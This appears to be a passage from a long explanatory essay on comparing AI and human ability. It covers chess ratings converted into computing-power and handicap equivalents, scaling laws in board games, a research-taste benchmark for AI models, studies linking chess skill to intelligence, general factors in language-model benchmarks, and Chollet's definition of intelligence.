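Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, using parameters chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers. They measured progress by the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of by time, and found that the multiplier doubled every 4.6 index points, compared with about 8 under Kokotajlo's parameters. With their estimate, the probability that better research taste alone would make each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the last rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes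 that the trend continues and that untested parts of research taste, such as choosing which problems to study, improve as fast.

Large changes don't require a fast rise in taste. The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't rely on superhuman taste, but its median forecast is still that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032.

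TasteVal gives researchers a clear score to improve, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, a drop of about 1.7 standard deviations on the model's scale. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also never tried this version, so their results might have fallen too.

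AI scored below people on another test of research judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Predicting colleagues' preferences is a different skill from designing experiments that work, and a model could disagree with the researchers and still be right. A single figure for "research taste" in human standard deviations doesn't distinguish between these skills.

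A model can also rank lower against humans on ordinary work than on specialised tests. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reported a trial of six models on the organisation's own work tasks. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

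## Comparing by computing power, time and handicap

Handicaps can separate two systems that both beat every person, which human ranks can't do. If one engine still beats the world champion after giving up a knight, and another can give up only a pawn and still win, the first has the larger lead over the champion. We can also give the weaker side more thinking time, computing power or pieces until the two sides score equally, and report the extra amount as the resource equivalent of the gap.

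Suppose engine B needs eight times as much thinking time as engine A to score 50% against it. This factor stays the same under any order-preserving rescaling of the ratings, because players who are level on one scale are level on all of them. Time also has a physical unit, so nobody has to choose a zero or a divisor, as Elo did for his ratings.

The factor depends on which side's resource we change. Say A leads by 210 points when both have the same time, and each doubling of time adds 30 points for A and 70 for B. If we give B more time, they draw level after three doublings, a factor of 8. If we cut A's time instead, they draw level after seven halvings, a factor of 128.

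### Sixty years of faster computers

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with computing power in five fields. For chess, they collected records of programs from 1957 to 2019 and measured computing power by the number of positions a program examined per second. The ratings up to 2006 come from games against people. The later data come from the World Computer Chess Championship, because people were by then too weak to be useful opponents. They fitted a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of computing power, and did the same in the other four fields with a measure of success from each.

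| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation the line accounts for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Average error of three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
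| Oil drilling (BP) | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Rating points and degrees have no common unit, but gains in each can be compared by the computing power they required. On these lines, cutting the forecast error by 1 °F took about 1,000 times as much computing power, and so did gaining 730 rating points in chess.

The evidence for the last two rows is weaker than for the others. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough detail to work out the computing power. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so a gain of 43 percentage points per tenfold increase would add up to 228 points, which is impossible for a success rate. This estimate fits the data only because Thompson and colleagues also estimated that drilling became 14 points harder every year, as companies used up the easier sites.

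### Faster machines and better programs

Programmers improved their software during the same decades, so the slope of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power isn't the effect of hardware alone. Computing power in chess grew by 38% a year, so a tenfold increase took about seven years. If better programming by itself added 100 points in those seven years, faster hardware accounts for only 142 of the 242, but the data would look the same with a different split between the two.

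It may be impossible to separate hardware from software completely. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek describes them as a causal loop, in which faster machines make new programming ideas possible. The Stockfish team, for example, develops the engine on what is effectively a supercomputer. When the engine then runs on a phone, the phone's speed doesn't reflect the computing power used to develop it.

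Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power causes better performance, because engineers in these fields have tested this directly and their employers have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. This is a good reason to believe that hardware helps, but it doesn't show how much of the 242 points comes from hardware. Thompson and colleagues also compared changes in rating with changes in computing power, so that two trends that merely rise together would not look related. The chess slope fell to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, while the Go slope fell only to 209. This test is strict, because programmers may need years to make full use of new hardware.

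Protein folding offers a cleaner test because the Rosetta@home project gave one method more and more computing power without changing anything else. On the hardest proteins, the fitted gain from a tenfold increase was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 points out of 100. The figure in the paper's text is 3%, ten times as much. Even 3 points would be less than half of the 6.7 points on the historical line, so better methods probably produced most of the historical gain.

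### From 665 points to 560 times the computing power

In July 2021 Stockfish had a rating of 3547, which was 665 points above Carlsen's peak of 2882. On the historical line for chess, the gap corresponds to a factor of

10^(665 / 242) ≈ 560

in computing power. The result is very sensitive to the slope, because the slope is in the exponent.

| Slope | Points per tenfold increase | Factor for 665 points |
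|---|---|---|
| Historical line for chess | 242 | 560 |
| Rule of thumb of the team behind Deep Blue | 200 | 2,100 |
| Changes instead of levels | 93 | 14 million |

Sampling error in the first slope alone gives a range from about 270 to 1,400. The two ratings also come from separate pools. If their zeros differ by 100 points, the factor must be multiplied or divided by 2.6, depending on which zero is higher.

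Even a precise factor would only compare two engines. An engine on the historical line with 1/560 of the computing power would have about the same rating as Carlsen. This doesn't mean that Stockfish is equivalent to 560 human brains, or that Carlsen would catch up if he had 560 times as long to think. Two hours for a game would become 47 days, and nobody has measured how much a person would gain from the extra time. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, far more than any person could, when it narrowly beat Kasparov in 1997. Their results were nearly equal, so positions per second can't be a common measure of what people and engines put into a game.

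### One program on slower machines

Running the same program at different speeds removes the effect of better software. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine and matched each limit to the computers of a particular year. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at the speed of a 1994 home computer, so Deep Blue's supercomputer would have been unnecessary with better software.

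Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeated the test with more direct measurements of old computers' speed and moved the date to 1997. The best home-computer programs of the time didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006. At that level, better software therefore added as much strength as about ten years of faster hardware, although some of the software improvement came from programmers having faster machines to work with.

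In the second test, Stockfish 8 repeatedly played a copy of itself that had half as much time.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost in the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,500,000 | 3302 | – |
| 8,700,000 | 3288 | 14 |
| 1,100,000 | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The first matches had only 100 games each, so a loss of 14 points could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. A tenfold cut in computing power lowers the rating by about 70 points at the top of this range and by about 840 at the bottom, so no single conversion between rating points and computing power holds for the whole range, even for one program.

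On this curve, Stockfish 8 falls from 3302 to Carlsen's 2882 when it has about 1/190 of its computing power. At the historical slope, the same 420-point drop would require cutting computing power by a factor of only 54. The curve also depends on the program. According to comments on Hippke's post, an older engine, Houdini 3, still gained 70 points per doubling at up to 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gain fell below 70 points at around 1 million.

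Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a large neural network, is less suited to old hardware. It needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000. Some old machines may lack the memory to run its larger networks at all, no matter how much time they have.

### What draws do to the curve

Draws cause part of the flattening at the top. If the faster copy wins 10% of games, loses 6% and draws the rest, it scores 52% and leads by 14 points. Without the draws, it wins 62.5% of the games and leads by 89 points. In the thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reports that when draws don't count, the gain per doubling falls much less as strength rises.

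Leaving out draws changes the rating gap but not the resource equivalent. A copy that wins as often as it loses is level with its opponent whether or not draws are counted, so a copy with half the speed still needs exactly twice the time to catch up. This is an advantage over ratings near the top of the chess scale, where the gaps depend heavily on draws and opening positions.

However, it is hard to tell when two engines are evenly matched if nearly every game is a draw. An extrapolation in *Doubling of time control* suggests that the engine Komodo would draw every game against a copy with twice its time once both were rated about 3700 to 3800. The two copies would then score equally whether the time factor was 1, 2 or anything in between. Testers could get a more precise answer by starting games from unbalanced positions, but the factor might then depend on the positions they chose.

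### Programs that learn from their own games

An engine's builders can also use computing power to train it before the games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of tokens. The networks learned by playing against themselves, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games.

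The best Hex programs for a given amount of training gained about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power. Jones set the rating of perfect play at zero, which is possible because an existing program plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 by 9. The gain was the same on every board size, but each step up in size required seven times as much training to reach perfect play. Having a given multiple of the opponent's computing power therefore predicted the same result on small and large boards, as long as neither program was close to perfect or random play.

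Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did a similar test with Connect Four and Pentago, a game with a rotating board. In both, playing strength grew in proportion to computing power raised to the power 0.55. If one program has k times the computing power of another, its expected score is

E = k^α / (1 + k^α)

where the exponent α is the number of rating points per tenfold increase, divided by 400. An α of 0.55 is therefore 220 points.

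| Programs | Where the computing power goes | Points per tenfold increase | Score with twice the computing power | Factor for a lead of 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training | 500 | 70% | 2.5 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training | 220 | 59% | 8.1 |
| Chess, 1957 to 2019 | Playing | 242 | 60% | 6.7 |
| Go, since 1990 | Playing | 246 | 60% | 6.5 |

A lead of 200 points predicts the same score in all these games, but gaining it took 2.5 times the computing power in Hex and 8.1 times in Connect Four. Ratings alone don't show this difference. Neumann and Gros suggest that the design of the networks could explain why Hex has a steeper slope, so the difference may not come from the games themselves. The similar figures for chess and Connect Four are probably a coincidence, because the chess line also includes 60 years of software improvements.

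Jones summarises the Hex result as a two-thirds chance of winning with twice the computing power, a little below the 70% that the slope implies. A simple game of chance gives exactly two thirds. Each player draws one random number for each unit of computing power, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. In this game α is 1, so strength on the win-odds scale equals computing power.

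Kaufman makes a similar guess about chess elsewhere in *The future of computer chess*, arguing that the ratio of two engines' scores should be close to the ratio of their speeds. The historical line gives a weaker relation, with an α of about 0.6, so ten times the speed gives odds of about 4 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Thompson and colleagues describe the same data as linear gains from exponential growth in computing power, which is true of ratings but not of strengths.

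More training can partly replace computing power during play, and vice versa. In Hex, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the computing power during the game to play equally well. Anyone reporting a resource equivalent for a trained program should therefore say which of the two they counted. A model that has far more training and uses little computing power during play will look very efficient if only play is counted, but much less so if training is included.

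### Pieces, stones and minutes

Chess players have long evened out unequal games by removing some of the stronger player's pieces (material odds) or giving that player less time (time odds). Engines that no longer lose to people on equal terms can still lose with a handicap. In January 2016, Komodo played four games against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura with a different handicap in each, such as playing without a pawn or giving Nakamura several free moves. They drew three and Komodo won the fourth. In 2020, Komodo gave up a knight in every game against the grandmaster David Smerdon and lost the match 5–1. Komodo's lead over Smerdon was probably worth less than a knight in games of that length, although six games are too few to estimate how much less.

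The result also depends on how well an engine plays from a losing position. An ordinary engine chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply as well as it would, so when it is missing a knight, it may rate a line that any grandmaster would win about the same as one where a grandmaster could easily go wrong. The team behind Leela Chess Zero has since trained networks to play without a piece, and these can beat grandmasters in fast games even without a knight. An engine may therefore become able to give a larger handicap without getting better at ordinary chess.

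Material is also an uneven unit, because an extra pawn is worth much more to a grandmaster than to a beginner. "A knight better" therefore means a larger rating gap between grandmasters than between beginners. To compare two engines by the material handicap they can give, both should play the same people at the same speed. The ranking would then remain valid even for engines stronger than every human, which human percentiles cannot distinguish.

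In Go, handicaps are part of the ranking system. The weaker player starts with extra stones, and among amateurs one stone makes up for a difference of about one rank. Thompson and colleagues used this to infer a Go program's rank from its opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones, then converted ranks to Elo with a table from the European Go Federation. The slope of 246 points therefore depends on that conversion, while a slope measured in stones would not.

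Time and computing power allow much finer steps. A post in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* points out that, for a given program, doubling the computer's speed is equivalent to doubling the thinking time. Testers can also cap the number of positions a program examines per move. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* describes a test of Stockfish with caps from one position to 256 million, meant to find where an ordinary person would again have a chance of winning.

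On Hippke's curve, Stockfish 8 is level with Carlsen at about 94,000 positions per move, which a four-core computer from around 2020 examines in 12 milliseconds. Because the engine's rating comes from games against other engines, only a match between the two could confirm the figure. Such a match would measure Carlsen's strength as the number of positions per move a particular program needs to equal him, and that number would not change if FIDE compressed its ratings again.

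Testers can also handicap an engine by making its task harder. Stockfish 15.1 loses 97 Elo points if it has to find the best two moves in each position instead of one, and 235 if it has to find the best five, according to *Useful data*, a copy of the Stockfish developers' measurements. The developers used unbalanced opening positions, which can widen such gaps.

### Computing power in AI research

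Outside games, a resource equivalent requires a scored task in which people and AI systems can use the same resource. TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research taste, was designed to meet these requirements. Models and human experts work through the same coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, and each get 40 hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI, within a limit of 120 hours overall. Their final score comes from test data they never see. The human experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand and were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments.

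Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn take the ratio of the computing times each needed to reach the lower final score. A model's multiplier is the geometric mean of these ratios across repeated attempts and tasks, which stops one very large ratio from dominating. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 means it would typically match the best expert's final result after about 17 of the 40 hours.

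Each attempt runs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2.3 represents time saved on the same hardware. This is not equivalent to running 2.3 processors side by side, because extra processors would allow more experiments at once but not more rounds of learning from the results.

Opus 5.5's lead looks very different in other units. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in wages, which is 32 times the $282 average for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 still did slightly better, scoring 1.14 on a scale where 0 is the starting baseline and 1 is the best expert's final score. Scores usually rise slowly near the end of an attempt, so a model that does only a little better can reach the expert's final score much sooner.

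For the same reason, the two measures show different trends in the same experiments. The doubling time of the computing multiplier fell from 14 months to 3, while the final score relative to the expert has doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. The multiplier is more useful to a company that wants to save computing time, and the final score to one that wants the best result from a fixed budget.

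Jaffe and Sherburn rejected an item response model because it measures ability in units unrelated to computing power and revises old scores whenever new data arrive. Their multiplier still depends on the eight tasks, the 40-hour budget and the particular experts, much as a rating depends on the pool of players.

### Gaps that no amount can close

More of a resource helps only if the weaker side can use it. Jones let trained Hex programs look at between 1 and 512 positions before each move, and each program improved for a while and then levelled off. If that level is below the opponent's, extra time won't close the gap, and the resource equivalent is infinite or doesn't exist. In theory, a chess program that searched every possible line to the end would play perfectly, but no computer could finish the search. In practice, looking further ahead hardly helped the Go program KataGo against its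 specially trained opponents.

Direct matches can also fail to show how large a gap is. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the old engine Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish 13. Their list ratings were 1,129 points apart, which predicts about three draws in 1,000 games. Rebel might match Stockfish if given enough extra time, but 1,000 losses don't show how much it would need. If Rebel still lost every game with 100 times as much time, we would know only that it needed more than that.

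TasteVal avoids the infinite values by reducing the stronger side's budget instead of increasing the weaker side's. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the experts needed an estimated 7% of o1's computing time to match its final score. Even 14 times as much time might not be enough for o1 to match the experts. Older models such as o1 often failed to improve much on their first solution and mostly adjusted that solution's settings, so they might never match them. Even with GPT-5, only 21% of attempts improved after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% with Claude Fable 5.1.

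Very weak models can't be compared directly with the experts, because the experts' computing time is the same for every model whose final score is below their first attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare early models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5.0, then link these comparisons to the experts through intermediate models. The links have the same weakness as those between chess lists. The ratio between two reference points varied by up to a factor of nine from one task to another, so GPT-4's multiplier of 0.03 is much less certain than a direct measurement.

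## From skill in particular domains to intelligence

A research-taste multiplier, like a chess rating or a percentile, describes how well a person or program does one kind of task. Calling strong chess players intelligent also implies that they would do well at tasks they haven't been tested on. To support that, we need evidence that people who are good at chess tend to be good at other things. Such evidence exists, but the connection is weaker than the reputation of chess suggests.

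### Chess players and intelligence tests

*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies, with 1,779 participants in total, that compared people's scores on cognitive tests with their chess ratings or their scores on a chess test. The average correlation was 0.24. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so cognitive ability accounted for about 6% of the variation in chess skill.

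A correlation of 0.24 also means that if we pick two of these people at random, the better chess player has the higher test score about 58% of the time, assuming both measures follow bell curves. The table gives this figure for each ability and group.

| Ability and group | Correlation with chess skill | Better player also has the higher test score |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical ability | 0.35 | 61% |
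| Verbal ability | 0.19 | 56% |
| Visuospatial ability | 0.13 | 54% |
| Fluid reasoning, under 18 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Fluid reasoning, adults | 0.11 | 54% |
| Fluid reasoning, unranked players | 0.32 | 60% |
| Fluid reasoning, ranked players | 0.14 | 54% |

Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, predicts chess skill better in children than in adults. The reason is unclear because age, skill level and type of measure all varied together. All the adults were ranked players, and most of the children were unranked. Researchers measured ranked players' skill by their ratings and unranked players' skill almost always by a chess test.

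People who play chess also score about half a standard deviation higher on cognitive tests than people who don't, according to *Does Far Transfer Exist?*. A random player would therefore outscore a random non-player about 64% of the time. This doesn't show that chess makes people more intelligent, because people with higher ability may be more likely to take up chess and do well at it, as *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* points out.

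### Studying only strong players

When everyone in a sample is good at chess, their skill varies little, which weakens its measured correlation with intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues' ranked samples had an average standard deviation of 148 rating points, compared with 200 in Elo's original system. The standard correction for this raises the correlation from 0.14 to about 0.19, still well below the 0.32 for unranked players. But the correction can't fully account for people who gave up chess before they had a rating.

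Selecting only strong players can even reverse the correlation between IQ and chess skill. In *Does Chess Need Intelligence?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested 57 children from school chess clubs and found that those with higher IQs generally played better. Among the 23 best players, who competed in tournaments, the correlation between IQ and rating was −0.51. Yet these 23 had a higher average IQ than the other children, 133 compared with 114.

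Practice probably explains this. A child can reach tournament level with a high IQ and moderate practice, or with a lower IQ and a lot of practice, but not with a low IQ and little practice. Among children who play in tournaments, those with lower IQs have therefore usually practised more. The correlation between IQ and practice in this group was −0.44. Holding practice constant shrinks the correlation between IQ and rating to about −0.32, which could be chance in so small a group.

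Rating databases can cause the same problem. Vaci, Gula and Bilalić (2014) showed in *Restricting range restricts conclusions* that the FIDE and German databases each covered about 120,000 players in 2008, but only the best German players had ratings that overlapped with those of the weakest FIDE players. A study based on FIDE's list leaves out most of the people who tried chess and stopped. Even if such a study found that intelligence hardly matters among masters, it could still matter for becoming one.

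### Practice over a lifetime

In *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*, Vaci et al. (2019) followed the careers of 90 Austrian chess players. They concluded that more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age. Practice alone explained 34% of the differences in rating, intelligence alone 5%, and the two together 47%, according to Hess (*Chess Player Study Shows Intelligence Alone Isn't Enough to Become a Master*). One of the researchers told the University of Graz that numerical intelligence helped most during games, while visual-spatial thinking hardly mattered. This fits the pattern in the meta-analysis.

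The statistician Bruno Wiesend disputes the study in *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* (2022). He points out that the players took the intelligence tests only once, in 2003 or 2004, but the ratings cover 22 years. The players were also volunteers, attracted partly by an offer to learn about their own intelligence. The most serious objection is that the statistical model treated about 20 ratings of the same player as if they came from 20 different people, even though the 90 players provided only 90 intelligence scores.

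Wiesend fitted a similar model to 90 German players and found that those who played more games had higher ratings. Once the model allowed each player a separate curve, playing more games no longer made a difference in adulthood. Strong players may simply play more. The journal that published the original study declined to publish Wiesend's critique. The German data contain no intelligence scores, so Wiesend couldn't test whether more intelligent players gain more from practice. That claim remains plausible, but 90 volunteers are too few to settle it.

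A high chess rating is therefore weak evidence of a person's intelligence. It is better evidence that the person has practised a lot.

### Why the connection can break in machines

Stockfish plays chess better than any person but can do nothing else. This is consistent with the correlation among people, which describes only the population that was tested. Anything that makes a person's brain work better can help with chess, arithmetic and reading, whereas Stockfish's developers built only what chess requires.

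How developers divide their resources can produce any correlation between two skills. Suppose every company has 100 units of computing power and splits them between training a program in chess and training it in law. A program with more chess training has less law training, so the skills are negatively correlated. If instead the companies have between 10 and 1,000 units and all split them evenly, the programs with more training are better at both, and the correlation is positive, even though the tasks and the learning method are the same.

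Even among general-purpose language models, chess can be a poor guide to other abilities. On ChessBenchLLM's list, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is rated more than 1,200 points above GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 is much newer and far more capable overall.

### Extracting a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, called *g*, explained this pattern. Researchers now look for such a general factor in AI models by treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark as a test.

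They start from a table with a row for each test taker and a column for each test. Chess can supply one too. The Amsterdam Chess Test, which bjbalas (2024), in *Science of Chess*, describes, has separate parts for choosing moves, predicting moves, remembering positions and answering questions about chess, and 259 Dutch players took it. The calculation has three steps:

1. Rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
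2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the weights, with squares adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of scores vary as much as possible between test takers.

This weighted sum is the first principal component. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, every test gets the same weight, and the component's share of the total variation is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

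If five tests all correlate with each other at r = 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance in scores. If the tests are unrelated, it still explains 20%, because the first component always explains at least as much variance as a single test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the share is typically 40% to 60% in human test batteries.

Such a component summarises the correlations but doesn't explain them. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise without any general ability. If each test draws on a random half of 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, any two tests share about 250 of their 500 abilities, so their scores correlate at 0.5. With twelve such tests, the first component accounts for 54% of the variation, well within the range for human test scores, although no single ability affects all the tests.

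### One factor or several?

In AI models the first component is usually larger than in people. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, counting the same model at different reasoning settings separately. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variation. Of two configurations picked at random, the one that does better on one benchmark also does better on another about 80% of the time. This is a much better basis for generalising than the 58% for human chess players.

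Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three and Maimon and colleagues found eight, according to Zhu's review. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), the figure is 75%.

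| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 66% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One factor; first component has 79% |

Part of the disagreement comes from using different rules to decide which factors are real. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component that accounts for more variation than a single test, together with a threshold for the total variation explained. Zhu's main rule is stricter. It keeps only components larger than those that random numbers would usually produce, which left one component.

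The choice of models matters at least as much. Recent models beat early ones on nearly every benchmark, so a table that mixes them will show strong correlations even if unrelated improvements caused the gains. Suppose release date accounts for 70% of the variation on each of twelve benchmarks, and the rest is unrelated from one benchmark to another. The benchmarks then correlate at 0.7, and the first principal component accounts for about 73% of the total variation. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5% to about 60%, so release date explains part of the general factor, but a large part remains.

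Krakauer found that the first component's share on four benchmarks was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models became more specialised when developers began training them to reason at length. But the later group contains only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would give the first component a share of about 60% on average. Zhu's larger and more recent sample shows no sign that the general factor has disappeared.

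The result also depends on the tests. In *BenchScope* (2026), the first component accounted for only 16.5% of the variation on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. The share is probably low in part because each column of the data is a single task, and success on one task depends partly on chance. A benchmark score averages over many tasks, which removes most of this chance variation. The second component separated models specialised in code from general ones. The later components depended on which models were in the sample.

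Small components can still matter when choosing a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), whose single capability scale resembles the Epoch index, cites an analysis that found a second component, which its author named "Claudiness". It describes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are. Two models with the same general score could therefore differ in coding ability. Zhu found that three factors predicted scores on a left-out benchmark better than one factor did, but the improvement was less than 4% of the variation in those scores, and with some prediction methods three factors did worse than one.

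These studies show that a language model's results on some tests predict its results on others well. But their data cover only language models, so they don't support the same inference for a chess engine.

### Who comes first in an average

When two systems are each better in a different domain, which one ranks higher overall depends on how we combine the domains. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's office-work list and behind it on Arena's text board. The table shows different ways of combining the two ratings.

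| Way of combining | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Carbon | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work only | 1856 | 1733 | Kimi |
| Conversation only | 1482 | 1527 | Gemini |
| Equal weights | 1669 | 1630 | Kimi |
| Conversation counts four times as much | 1557 | 1568 | Gemini |
| Equal weights, gaps in conversation tripled | 1651 | 1657 | Gemini |

The last row uses a divisor of 1,200 instead of 400 for the conversation ratings and keeps 1500 fixed. This changes no predicted score, but it puts Gemini first in the average.

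Dividing each rating by its list's rating spread would remove the choice of divisor, but the spread depends on which models are on the list. A general factor doesn't avoid the problem either, because it gives more weight to tests that correlate strongly with the others, and these may not be the tests that matter most. Adding three more coding benchmarks, for example, would make coding count for more in the general score. In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks, the weights ranged only from 0.44 to 0.46, so the general score was almost a plain average of the rescaled scores.

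If one system is at least as good as another in every domain and better in some, it ranks higher overall under any positive weighting of the domains and any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order. We can therefore safely say that the best language models of 2026 are more capable overall than GPT-3 was. When each system leads in some domains, as Kimi and Gemini do, we have to decide how much each domain counts before we can say which is more intelligent.

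### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He rejects the idea that any collection of skills, however broad, amounts to intelligence. A developer can give a system skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone doesn't show how well the system would learn something new.

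In simplified form, the measure for one task is

intelligence ∝ difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

where the difficulty of generalising depends on how much the task differs from what the system has already seen. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and learn chess from scratch. One reaches a rating of 2000 after a thousand games and the other after a million. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. The number of games needed to reach a given level is a resource equivalent, so rescaling the ratings wouldn't change it.

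By this definition, even a person's chess rating is weak evidence of their intelligence unless we know how much they practised. For example, some of the elite schoolchildren with lower IQs had reached a high rating through more practice. Stockfish's rating reflects decades of work by programmers and an enormous number of test games, which count as built-in knowledge and experience.

The definition is hard to apply because nobody knows how to measure a chess player's inherited abilities and a language model's trillions of words of training text in the same unit. It also doesn't solve the weighting problem, because the full measure is an average over a set of tasks, and someone has to decide which tasks to include and how much each counts.

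Chollet designed the ARC tests to come closer to measuring efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require little knowledge, and everyone sees the same few examples. In a 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, Chollet called the first version, ARC-AGI-1, the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence. In his view, failing it shows an almost complete inability to adapt to unfamiliar problems, but passing shows only that the ability is above zero.

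OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the benchmark, compared with 60% for the average person, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025). A few months earlier, OpenAI had announced that o3 had a Codeforces rating of 2727, far above that of most human contestants. The two results may come from different versions of the model, but they show how far skill at a much-practised task can exceed performance on unfamiliar puzzles. Since o3 is several generations old, these results don't describe today's models.

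A high ARC score would also need careful interpretation, because the test limits how many examples of each rule a model sees but not how much its developers trained it on similar puzzles beforehand. With enough of that training, solving ARC puzzles becomes one more trained skill. As in programming contests, the result may also depend on a large amount of computation, which the score doesn't measure.

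### Does intelligence have an upper bound?

In March 2026 Chollet went further and argued that intelligence has an upper limit, because it is a ratio and no learner can extract more from its experience than the experience contains. Chollet compared raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" instead of building a taller tower, since a nearly round ball can't get much rounder. Chollet thinks people are fairly close to the limit and can use tools to match many of a machine's other advantages, such as a perfect memory.

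Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that an "IQ of 10,000" is meaningless but argues that there is no single limit on intelligence for people to be close to. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method is best on all possible problems. People may be close to the optimum for the problems their ancestors faced and far from it for others. Towell's main example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule affect each other at once. People can hold only about seven things in mind at a time. A notebook lets them store more, but they still can't think about all of it at once. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures that human experts could not work out.

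The theorem by itself is weak support, because it averages over every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern, and the real world is much more orderly. AlphaFold is a better argument. It shows that a limit on learning efficiency isn't a limit on skill, though it doesn't show that a machine learns more efficiently than people, since it trained on more than 100,000 known structures. If people learn at 80% of the best possible efficiency, a perfect learner would need 80 games to learn what takes a person 100. A less efficient program that plays 10 million games can still become much better than both.

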